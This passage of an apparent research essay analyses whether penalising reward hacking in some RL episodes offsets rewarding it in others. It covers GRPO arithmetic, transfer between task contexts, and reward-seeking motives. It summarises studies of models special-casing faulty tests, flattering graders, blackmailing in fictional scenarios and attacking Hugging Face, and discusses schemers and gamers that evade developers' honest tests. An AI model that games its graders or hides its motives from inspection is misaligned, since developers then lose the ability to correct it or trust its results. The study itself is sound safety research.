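*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise. One version of its method subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains attempts at many different tasks. Every attempt in the batch has the same divisor, so the gaps keep their relative sizes. In the second mix, the batch standard deviation would be about 0.42, and the net pressure would be about −0.12. Some distortion can return in small batches, because a batch that contains a punished episode has a larger divisor than one that doesn't.

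Either variant would make the raw break-even sum a better guide to the direction of training. But in Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, GRPO, which keeps the division, improved performance on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, which drops it, stalled. If hacking is more common where honest reward is scarce, slower progress on hard problems could prolong the period in which exploits are attractive. The simulation contained no exploits, so it can't show which effect is larger.

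Direct comparisons between variants don't settle the matter either. Hu and colleagues trained a model on 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With GRPO, accuracy reached 95% on those questions and 0% on the 2025 competition. With their own method, it reached 71% and 2.5%. When the model had 16 tries at each of the 2025 questions, it solved 40% of them with their method and 0.4% with GRPO. Their method seems to produce less memorisation, but the two methods also estimate the KL penalty differently, and 30 questions is a very small training set.

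In a separate experiment with a learned reward model, Hu and colleagues found that GRPO's reward rose quickly while the model drifted far from its starting point, which they took as a sign of reward hacking. The final benchmark scores were nearly the same, at 46.8 for GRPO and 46.7 for their method. They cite a much larger study, ScaleRL, which found batch-level division only slightly better. None of these experiments measured how often a model gamed its grader.

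### Training needs examples of gaming

All of these weights apply only when the group contains both honest and gaming-driven attempts. If every attempt is of one kind, the algorithm can compare those attempts with each other, but it gets no information about whether the other kind would have earned more or less.

If each of the 16 attempts at a task has a 10% chance of being gaming-driven, about 81% of groups contain at least one gaming attempt. If the chance is 0.1%, only 1.6% do. If developers punish gaming in 1% of episodes, then at the 0.1% chance, roughly one group in 6,300 contains a gaming attempt that is punished. With 64 groups per training step, such a group would appear about once every hundred steps.

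The attempts in a group must also receive different rewards, because when all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on the mathematics problems they studied. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples others. This avoids wasted computation but does not make a model produce behaviour it almost never produces.

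Without division by the standard deviation, a rare gaming attempt receives the full penalty when it occurs. If one attempt in a group of 16 is gaming and has a gap of −10, its advantage is about −9.4, so the signal is irregular but correct on average. GRPO limits the advantage to −3.87, because no attempt in a group of 16 can be more than 3.87 standard deviations from the mean. The large-group formula would allow a weight of over 30 when *p* is 0.001, so it greatly overstates the effect of a rare penalty in a group of realistic size.

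Gaming may also be more common on some tasks than on others. If a model games in 10% of attempts at tasks where exploits work and in 0.1% of attempts at tasks where they fail, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) in plain policy gradient makes the same gap count 90 times as much on the tasks where exploits work. A developer could therefore add many episodes that punish gaming with almost no effect.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments that fit this account. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Such a prompt presumably gives training more gaming attempts to reinforce. EleutherAI, however, suspects that learning was slow because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a propensity to hack from one coding problem to the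 next.

Sampling can favour one motive even when the reward gap is zero. In Rad and colleagues' theory, when several correct approaches to a problem earn the same reward, training converges on whichever was most common at the start. Suppose that half of all attempts fail, 45% reach the right answer by honest work and 5% reach it by gaming. Both successful routes get the same positive advantage, but the honest route receives nine times as many reinforcing updates. Ordinary tasks with an accurate grader might therefore strengthen whichever motive is already dominant, whether it is aligned or gaming.

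The break-even formula does not capture this effect, because it treats the choice of motive separately from the chance of success. The effect depends on the theory's assumption that training adjusts each approach independently, but in a real model, honest and gaming-driven solutions to the same problem share most of their parameters. Nobody has tested whether the effect holds for motives.

### Credit for the whole response

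GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a model writes three paragraphs about what the tests probably check and then solves the problem honestly, a passing grade reinforces those paragraphs along with the solution. It also reinforces an attempted hack that accompanies a correct answer.

The standard form of GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues show that accepted responses therefore get more reinforcement per token when they are short, and rejected responses get less discouragement per token when they are long. A 50-token lookup table that passes the tests would get four times the reinforcement per token of a 200-token general function. A response that reasons at length about gaming the grader and then fails would be discouraged less per token than a short failed attempt. Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

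*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) provides the main evidence that reinforcing the reasoning can matter. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

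The researchers first generated answers with an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled up to ten answers per problem to find honest ones, removed the remaining hacks with a language-model judge, and checked the results by hand, which caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They fine-tuned the model on the 146 honest examples that were left, with the instruction to hack removed from the prompt.

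The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same type. Hacking fell when the researchers trained on honest answers and left the instruction in the prompt.

The reasoning in the training examples is a likely explanation. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it noticed that a test gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, considered a workaround and then wrote the correct function. Most examples were less suspicious. The researchers drew ten at random and judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

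Another possibility is *subliminal learning*, in which a model's outputs carry hidden traces of its tendencies that affect other copies of the same model. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, it ended higher than after training with the instruction left in. Subliminal learning alone should not transfer to different models like this, though it may have contributed to the larger effect in GPT-4o-mini.

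These results suggest that the honest answers reduce hacking, while the reasoning about tests increases it. The second effect can outweigh the first in a model that rarely hacks, because the honest answers have less hacking to displace than in a model that already hacks often.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also reports that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on hacks alone. One commenter on the post pointed out that this comparison is less striking than it sounds, because the standard training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the model could learn to hack mainly when told to.

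### Would the same thing happen in reinforcement learning?

The study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates chosen examples and receives no reward. It also depended on changing the prompt between generating the examples and training on them. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same prompt for both, and the researchers say their mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They confirmed the mechanism only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

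Unlike imitation, GRPO also compares attempts with each other, so reasoning about the tests becomes more common only if attempts that contain it score higher on average than attempts that don't. Suppose, for illustration, that attempts without such reasoning pass 60% of the time. Attempts with it turn into hacks 28% of the time, and an accurate grader rejects every hack. If the other 72% pass at the usual rate, attempts with the reasoning pass 43% of the time overall, and training discourages the reasoning.

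But close attention to the tests might also improve honest work. If it raised the pass rate of the honest attempts to 90%, attempts with this reasoning would pass 65% of the time. Training would then reinforce the reasoning even though every hack failed. The penalties on the hacks would still discourage hacking, so it could fall overall. The fine-tuning results are a reason to check the net effect, because they show that more reasoning about tests can lead to more hacking even when the model never sees a successful hack.

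### What token-level credit would change

The simplest alternative is to reinforce only the final answer and leave the reasoning out of the update. Commenters on the post proposed versions of this, such as training on the answers alone or masking the reasoning tokens, but the researchers had not run them. If hacking stopped rising under this training, that would be good evidence that the reasoning text was responsible. Leaving the reasoning out of the update would not guarantee that it stayed the same, since the reasoning and the answer come from the same parameters.

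A more ambitious method would credit each step with the change it makes to the expected reward. Suppose a model passes 60% of the time when it works honestly. It then writes that it could special-case a faulty test, and from that point it hacks 28% of the time. With an accurate grader, which rejects the hacks, its chance of reward falls from 60% to 43%, so the step gets −0.17. If the model then decides to write the correct function, its chance returns to 60% and the decision gets +0.17. Whole-response credit would reinforce both steps equally if the final answer passed.

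If the grader always accepts the special case, the signs reverse. Considering the hack raises the chance of reward from 60% to about 71%, and deciding against it lowers the chance again, so token-level credit would discourage the decision to be honest. Token-level credit removes the accidental reinforcement of harmless or abandoned thoughts about the grader, but when an exploit works, it more precisely reinforces the thought that led to it.

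Existing methods approximate this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes VPPO, which uses a second model to find the first error in a solution, then rewards the steps before it and penalises those after it. Another method, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning about code only if the code also passes its tests. Neither method targets reasoning about the grader, which could still earn credit when the answer passes. The model that scores the steps can also make mistakes that a gamer could exploit. According to the survey, some models trained this way pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, which raises their scores without making their answers more accurate.

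## Do the two kinds of episode act on the same tendency?

The break-even sum treats gaming as a single tendency that every episode pushes up or down. A model could instead have a separate tendency for each kind of task. Even very large penalties for flattering a judge in essay tasks would then do nothing to stop the model from special-casing tests in coding tasks. Cancellation depends on *transfer*, which is how far an update in one kind of episode changes behaviour in another.

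### A general drive or separate habits

A model can exploit a grader out of narrow habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always adds a marker telling the test software to skip difficult tests. It can do this without considering how its work is graded. They contrast such habits with *reward-seeking*, a broad tendency to form beliefs about what the grader rewards and act on them. A penalty for habitually skipping tests should weaken that habit and little else, but if the skipping comes from reward-seeking, the same penalty might also reduce flattery in essays.

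Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs. They fine-tune two copies of the model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 40 percentage points. A model with only narrow habits should show little or no gap.

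They applied this test to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the model's preference for other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests this is because tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function, whereas a habit works only on certain tasks.

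However, training a model to hack does not always produce a strong general drive. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to exploit graders. The gap was 86 points in the trained gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original model. The difference was far smaller in Kimi K2.5. These results make a shared tendency plausible, but they don't show how much a penalty in one context would reduce gaming in another.

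### When a general drive beats local habits

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning should produce reward-seeking. In each training environment (a family of similar tasks), the *propensity*, *p*, is the chance that an attempt involves reasoning about reward. Attempts with such reasoning earn an average reward of *S*, the *reward-seeking skill*, and the others earn an average of *L*, the *local skill*. The *skill gap* is *S* − *L*, and the average reward across all attempts is *p·S* + (1 − *p*)·*L*.

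Both skills improve with practice, at speeds set by their *learnabilities*, *α* and *β*. Under plain policy gradient, these assumptions give three equations for a single environment:

change in log-odds of *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*S* − *L*)

change in log-odds of *S* = *α* × *p* × *S*(1 − *S*)

change in log-odds of *L* = *β* × (1 − *p*) × *L*(1 − *L*)

The first equation is the break-even formula, with the skill gap serving as the reward gap. The other two describe how each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. If reward-seeking is rare at the start, the local skill gets nearly all the practice and may close the gap before reward-seeking spreads. According to the post, reward-seeking can still win if it starts with an advantage that the local skill is slow to close, or if it starts level and improves much faster.

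Transfer changes the outcome when there are many environments. Suppose a tenth of each update to the reward-seeking propensity carries over to every other environment. With 100 identical environments, the propensity in each one gets 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times the push it would get alone. If local skills do not transfer, they improve no faster than before, so reward-seeking has a much better chance of spreading before they catch up.

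*Critical diversity* is the post's term for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. It is higher when reward-seeking starts rarer, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. The first equation suggests this is because the push is roughly proportional to *p* when *p* is small, so a tendency that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments.

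Simulations with up to 10,000 varied environments gave a similar pattern when reward-seeking had an average advantage and transferred at least as well as local skills. The first condition matters for cancellation because, if reward-seeking did worse on average, transfer would accumulate the pressure against it, and more diverse training should make it less common. The post concentrates on the case where reward-seeking helps. In its model, both skills can reach full reward, so any disadvantage for reward-seeking could eventually disappear. Modeling a grader that always catches a certain exploit would require a permanently lower ceiling on *S* for attempts that use it.

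The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt falls into one of two classes, that reward-seeking is a single number, and that transferred updates add together. It also assumes that improving at a task by ordinary means does not improve reward-seeking attempts at the same task. Relaxing that last assumption would make reward-seeking win more easily, since a model that games its grader can usually use everything it knows about the task. The post proposes small experiments to measure these quantities in language models but reports none.

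One commenter objected that the model doesn't account for the effort of learning a skill. If reward-seeking depends on local skill in every environment, an AI model may do better to learn the local skill without the extra reasoning. Another commenter noted that drives specific to one context might make the best strategies there easier to find, and the learnabilities would then favour local habits.

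For cancellation, the most important objection in the comments is that reward-seeking isn't the only thing that generalises. Arithmetic also transfers widely. An aligned motive could too, because "do what the developers intended" applies to as many tasks as "do what the grader rewards". The post treats reward-seeking as general and the alternative as local. If an aligned motive transfers equally well, diversity by itself favours neither motive, and the outcome depends on the average reward gap.

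### Opposite pressures in two contexts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of episodes are leaky tasks, where gaming earns 0.8 more than honest work, and 40% are guarded tasks, where gaming earns 0.2 less. In the other episodes, both earn the same. If learning transfers fully between the two kinds of task, so that both act on a single tendency, the average gap in reward across all episodes is 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04, and gaming declines everywhere.

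Now suppose the model has one tendency to game on leaky tasks, with probability *p*, and another on guarded tasks, with probability *q*. A fraction *c* of each update carries over from one to the other:

change in log-odds of *p* = 0.04 × *p*(1 − *p*) − *c* × 0.08 × *q*(1 − *q*)

change in log-odds of *q* = *c* × 0.04 × *p*(1 − *p*) − 0.08 × *q*(1 − *q*)

If gaming starts out equally common on both kinds of task, it becomes less common on leaky tasks only if *c* is above 0.5. If it starts at 1% on leaky tasks and 0.1% on guarded tasks, it becomes more common on leaky tasks even with full transfer, because the model games guarded tasks too rarely for the penalties to offset the rewards from leaky tasks.

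Suppose the log-odds of gaming on each kind of task are the sum of a general drive and a habit specific to that kind. Each episode changes the drive and the habit for its own kind of task, and *c* depends on how fast the drive changes relative to the habit. If both change at the same speed, half of every update carries over to the other kind and *c* is 0.5. For *c* to be 0.9, the drive has to change nine times as fast as the habit.

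Even then, the decline on leaky tasks is temporary. Guarded episodes weaken the general drive, but only leaky episodes change the habit specific to leaky tasks, and they always strengthen it. As gaming disappears from guarded tasks, there are fewer attempts to penalise, so the pressure on the general drive fades while the habit keeps growing. In this continuous model, gaming on leaky tasks eventually recovers for any *c* below 1.

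The table shows what happens if gaming starts at 1% on both kinds of task. One unit of time is how long it would take to halve gaming if transfer were complete.

| Fraction of each update that transfers | Lowest level of gaming on leaky tasks | Time until it starts to rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.98% | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.79% | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.14% | 24 |
| 0.99 | about 1 in 9 million | several hundred thousand |

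With *c* at 0.8, guarded episodes barely help, even though they exert twice the total pressure of leaky ones. With *c* at 0.99, the recovery comes so late that no real training run would reach it.

Finite training can also prevent a recovery because it may never sample a very rare behaviour. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 groups of 16 attempts would include about 51,000 attempts at leaky tasks. If gaming had fallen to one attempt in a million, the run would probably contain no gaming to reinforce. At 0.45%, there would be about 230 gaming attempts, which is enough for the habit to grow.

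A delay may also be enough if the model learns to solve the leaky tasks honestly in the meantime, because it then has little to gain from the exploit. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* makes a related point about "rich-get-richer" training, in which the strategies a model explores first can determine what it finally learns. Guarded episodes early in training could therefore have a lasting effect even if their direct pressure is temporary.

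However, *c* may fall during training as the model learns to tell the two contexts apart. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents a theory of how reasoning strategies spread from training prompts to new ones. The theory includes a quantity similar to *c*, and it assumes that the features of the training prompt and the new prompt overlap and that transfer is positive. A visible difference between the contexts, such as a different file layout in guarded tasks, could reduce that overlap.

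### Does gaming spread from one task to another?

Reward hacking often spreads to tasks where the model never practised it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on a number puzzle also cheated on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and, less often, on harder problems from LeetCode. *Countdown-Code* attributes the lower rate to hacks being more difficult to carry out on hard problems, but weaker transfer could also explain it.

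The tasks can differ much more than that. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a "Hacker" model that learned to exploit graders in one domain and was then tested in others. Training it to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, though nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

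The paper's countermeasure also transferred, but less strongly. When the researchers trained it on sycophancy, code gaming fell from 61.3% to 48.2%, a drop of about 0.5 in log-odds. Training the Hacker on sycophancy had raised it by 2.2. The two figures come from different procedures and starting points, so their ratio does not measure *c*. Still, they suggest that gaming and its correction could transfer by different amounts between the same two domains. If gaming spreads more easily than its correction, using a single value of *c* makes cancellation look easier than it is.

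EleutherAI suspects that hacking transfers little in Qwen 3 models, even from one coding problem to another, so transfer probably depends on the model as well as the tasks.

### Rewarding a behaviour in one context and penalising it in another

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran an experiment similar to the two-context example, but with harmful answers in place of gaming. They trained OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-20b on harmful requests that each appeared twice, once plainly and once rewritten as a mathematics problem. A judge rewarded helpful answers to the rewritten version, and training penalised compliance with the plain version.

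After 60 steps, the rate of harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82% on new requests in mathematical form, but had barely changed on plain requests. The behaviour spread somewhat to requests rewritten as code, but hardly at all to requests framed as a narrative scene. The training therefore produced something much more like a habit triggered by the form of the request than a general willingness to cause harm.

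The penalties in the guarded context may have had little effect because there was little to penalise from the start. The original model gave no harmful answers to the plain test requests, so it probably gave few to the plain training requests either. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the model had often complied with plain requests.

Khursheed and colleagues also tried to strengthen the opposing motive beforehand by training models to follow a constitution that included rules against causing harm and against gaming evaluations. After 60 steps of the conflicting training, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of the rewritten requests, and by step 120 they had reached about the same rate as the original model. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate at step 120 was 65%.

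The reasoning of these models suggests why the rule did not transfer. Before 92% of their harmful answers, it included an argument that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b without the constitution. The models seem to have kept the rule and learned an exception to it. If a gaming model can do the same, rewarding honest work elsewhere may strengthen its general commitment to honesty without removing the exploit.

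In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded hacking in coding environments. The hack rate of gpt-oss-20b rose from 3% to 38% on a set of impossible programming problems, but only slightly on software-repair tasks and on single-turn tasks with obvious loopholes. Models trained on the constitution also learned to hack, and mixing in rewards for following the constitution did not reduce the hacking. However, these models still hacked less than gpt-oss-20b on the single-turn tasks, which were unlike the coding environments. The constitution's influence lasted longest where the hacking rewards did not directly oppose it.

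Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied penalties for breaking stated rules, a behavior closer to gaming. Shen used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to carry out workflows with limits, such as a maximum number of calls to an outside service. On some tasks, exceeding the limit always earned more than the best result within it. Other tasks allowed the extra calls.

At one stage of training, the model broke the limit profitably in 18.8% of attempts when a quarter of its training tasks contained such a conflict, and in 81.3% when every task did. But with continued training on the first mixture, the rate reached 97.9% after 128 updates. Breaking the rules did not earn less reward on the ordinary tasks, so those tasks only diluted the pressure to break the limit and should not be counted as protection against it.

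Shen then added a penalty for any violation. One model trained with this penalty on a workflow for repairing software and publishing test results. It committed no violations in 48 restricted attempts at that workflow. On a resource-allocation task that it had never trained on, it broke the rules profitably in 27.4% of attempts, compared with 45.2% for a model with the same training but no penalty. The penalty's effect transferred to the new task, though far from completely. The difference doesn't show that the penalty reduced an existing tendency on the allocation task. The model without the penalty may have learned to break rules during training and carried that over, in which case the penalty mainly prevented the spread.

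Transfer was stronger in another test from the same study, where models trained on resource tasks faced new workflows in which the rules about evidence changed partway through. Models trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for those trained without it. The advantage was only 10.9 percentage points when the new workflows also included a permission that the owner revoked and later partly restored. A developer who measured *c* on one pair of tasks would therefore learn little about the next pair.

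### Chat training and agentic behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes the best-known case of incomplete transfer. Models learned to exploit graders in Anthropic's own coding environments and then misbehaved more broadly. Safety training on chat-style prompts made their behaviour look good in chat, but misbehaviour remained in agentic settings, where a model acts through tools.

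Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern with supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of deliberately insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On ordinary questions, less than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the model was instructed in a system prompt to format its answers like code, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

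The order of training made a large difference. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 chat examples, only 0.41% of its answers to code-formatted questions were misaligned. That was still about ten times the rate on ordinary questions, but far below the 25.0% after training on the mixture with 90% insecure code. The two-context model can explain this. In the mixture, the insecure examples kept reinforcing the behaviour in the code context. Once those examples stopped, even partial transfer from chat training could weaken it.

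*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports later work at Anthropic that both supports and limits the 2025 finding. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios where they acted through tools. Nearly all of their safety training was chat without tools, and the researchers concluded that this gap was largely responsible. Adding tool definitions to the chat environments substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools didn't help with the users' requests.

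Yet chat data could also transfer well. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data produced the same improvement as training on about 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test scenarios. About 10,000 examples of the model simply declining to misbehave in scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The content of the training examples mattered more than how closely they resembled the test.

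These experiments concerned blackmail and sabotage, and most used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't directly measure transfer for gaming. They also had no opposing reward. Kutasov and colleagues believe the misbehaviour came mainly from patterns in the pretraining text, and they found that alignment kept improving during later reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues, by contrast, studied models whose training had rewarded hacking. Good advice in chat may be enough to displace a tendency that nothing else reinforces, but an exploitable coding environment would keep reinforcing it.

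## Does a model that predicts its grader ever lose to an aligned one?

Transfer can weaken gaming only if gaming scores lower than honest work somewhere in training. A gaming model that predicts its grader well can avoid most of these lower scores by working honestly wherever honest work scores higher.

Suppose a calibrated gamer and an aligned model have the same abilities and receive the same prompts. In each situation it can distinguish, the gamer picks the output with the highest expected reward. It could also pick the aligned model's output, so its choice scores at least as well on average in each situation, and therefore across training as a whole. Where honest work has the highest expected reward, the two models behave the same way and tie.

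The argument concerns averages, so the gamer can still score lower than the aligned model on individual episodes. In the earlier calendar task, suppose an honest program passes 80% of the time and a lookup table passes unless hidden tests run. The gamer can't predict when they will run. If they run on 10% of tasks, the table averages 0.9, so the gamer uses it. It then averages 0.8 less than the aligned model on tasks with hidden tests and 0.2 more on the rest, for an overall gap of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = +0.10 in the gamer's favor.

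| Share of tasks with hidden tests | Gap for a gamer that always uses the table | Gap for a calibrated gamer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.30 | 0 |

Adding hidden tests selects against gamers that keep using the shortcut. A calibrated gamer switches to honest programs once the share of hidden tests passes 20%. After that, it earns the same reward as an aligned model, so adding more hidden tests doesn't weaken its motive.

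### Why training might favour reward-seekers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2023 that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will want reward, because many goals can produce rewarded actions. He still considers goals close to reward a natural result of training, since a model that understands its situation and wants reward will tend to get it. Goals that differ from reward are also easier to train away. For example, a model driven by curiosity would lose reward on tasks where exploring doesn't help.

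Carlsmith contrasts reward-seekers with models that want the thing the grader rewards but don't care about the grading itself. If training rewards collecting gold coins, a model that wants gold coins scores about as well as a reward-seeker, as long as neither can tamper with the grader. But when incorrect programs can pass the tests in a coding task, an aligned model that wants correct programs can earn less reward than either a reward-seeker or a model that wants to pass the tests.

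Alex Mallen of Redwood Research develops the argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), which calls a motivation *fit* if the behaviour it causes helps it keep its influence over the model. If reward alone decides which motivations survive, reward-seekers have maximum fitness. So do *schemers*, which seek reward to gain power later, and well-tuned collections of narrower motives. When the reward is flawed, the developers' intended motivation is less fit than these. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the motivations with maximum fitness all lead to the same behaviour, so the reward can't separate them.

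Mallen allows that reward-seeking may not win. Current models finish training well short of the maximum reward, in part because they never try some of the available hacks. An aligned motive might also survive if the model also has a few bad habits that earn it the reward it would otherwise miss. For instance, a model could want to write correct programs but habitually special-case faulty tests. Such a model could earn as much reward as a calibrated gamer on familiar tasks, but not on new ones where it had no suitable habit.

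Developers can also narrow the gap by changing the instructions. If the training prompt explicitly permits a hack, a model that follows instructions can use it too, and the gamer loses its advantage.

### Selection by developers

A model can earn the maximum reward and still fail the developers' inspection. *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, Redwood Research, 2026) describes "honest tests", which truthfully offer a model high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain or discard it, while an aligned model should refuse. The reward-seeking model would therefore lose to the aligned one even if it had predicted the reward perfectly.

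Reward-seekers are one kind of what Mallen calls *fitness-seekers*. Other kinds might want each action reinforced, or might want to be deployed. A model that wants to be deployed would refuse the offer in an honest test, because accepting could prevent its deployment. The calibrated-gamer argument applies here too, since the developers' inspection is one more grader to predict. Honest tests would therefore remove ordinary reward-seekers but not models that understand how developers choose what to deploy.

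The tests may not catch even ordinary reward-seekers for long. They work only if the model believes the offer, and training it on the results could teach it that such offers are traps.

### When the gamer is wrong about the grader

The calibrated-gamer argument depends on the gamer knowing enough about the grader to choose well. Suppose hidden tests run on 30% of the calendar tasks, but the gamer believes they run on 10%. It keeps using the table and earns 0.7 per task, while honest work earns 0.8, so the aligned motive has an advantage of 0.1 per task.

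Models do make this kind of mistake. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), from OpenAI, notes that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test and still draw the wrong conclusion about what earns reward, for example by deciding to follow every instruction when the test rewards refusing dangerous ones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had reasoned at length about their test's scorer. They wrongly believed that it checked how they had obtained their answers.

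How long the advantage lasts depends on what training changes. When a shortcut fails, the resulting update could weaken the model's drive to seek reward, or it could correct the model's prediction and leave the drive intact. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward. For the same reason, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) predicts that fitness-seekers will need little data to adapt to new incentives.

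Suppose the gamer's average loss starts at 0.1 and halves every 100 training steps as its predictions improve. Over an unlimited run, its losses add up to about as much as 144 steps at the original loss. If it learns ten times more slowly, the total is ten times larger. Either way, the total pressure against gaming is finite, and developers can't increase it much by training longer on the same checks. It could still be enough if it makes gaming very rare before the gamer becomes skilled.

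Some of a model's mistaken beliefs about its grader may last because the model stops testing them. *The behavioral selection model* describes a model that tries a hack early in training and gets caught a few times. It may never try the hack again, even if a subtler version would earn more reward than honest work. While it avoids the hack, it earns the same reward as the aligned model, so training doesn't weaken its gaming motive any further. But it also never gets the reward that would have strengthened that motive.

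A gamer can also lose because it is worse at honest work. If it has practised shortcuts while an aligned model practised programming, it might solve only 50% of the tasks on which shortcuts fail, compared with the aligned model's 80%. The gap on those tasks is −0.3 even if the gamer correctly predicts every check. The aligned model keeps this advantage until the gamer has practised enough to catch up.

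### When the grader is hard to predict

A calibrated gamer doesn't necessarily lose to an aligned model when the grader is unpredictable. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that a fitness-seeker would guess how developers might check its work and try to do well across the possibilities. If careful, honest work is the safest way to pass most of the possible checks, a calibrated gamer does that work and scores the same as the aligned model.

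An aligned model has the advantage when a training gamer trusts a weak clue about its grader too much. Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint from OpenAI's capabilities training for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained what looked like stray metadata about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. If the real grader had followed the user's request, a model that did as it was told would have scored higher.

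Suppose such hints are right in 30% of tasks and the user's instruction is right in the other 70%. A model that always follows the hint earns 0.4 less on average than one that follows the instruction. A calibrated gamer would follow the hints only if they were right more than half the time.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that OpenAI's model increasingly favoured reward hints over direct instructions during capabilities training. If misleading hints had been common in that training, the trend would probably have gone the other way. The model may have learned that clues about grading are usually worth following. Its trust in those clues could then be well calibrated in training but badly wrong in an environment designed to mislead it.

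A gamer that predicts the reward perfectly can also lose. Training algorithms often limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, so very large rewards may bring no additional reinforcement. Suppose a gamble earns 30 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always earns 2. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 3, but if the algorithm treats every reward above 5 as 5, the gamble averages only 0.5 and the safe action is reinforced more.

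*Fitness-Seekers* mentions that this kind of limit may give models that seek influence directly an advantage over models that maximise reward. It also suggests that a reward-seeker could adapt by caring less about very large rewards. The problem mostly disappears with pass/fail grading, because there are no unusually large rewards to chase.

### When thinking about the grader has a cost

A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that slowness should count against a motive only if it lowers the reward. Reasoning about the grader can lower the reward when tokens are limited or long answers are penalized.

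Suppose a gamer considers the grader on every task, and doing so lowers its reward by 0.02. On some tasks it finds an exploit that earns 0.2 more than honest work. If exploits exist on 5% of tasks, they add an average of 0.01, so the aligned model averages 0.01 more reward than the gamer. If they exist on 20%, they add 0.04, and the gamer averages 0.02 more. The two models get the same average reward when exploits exist on 10% of tasks.

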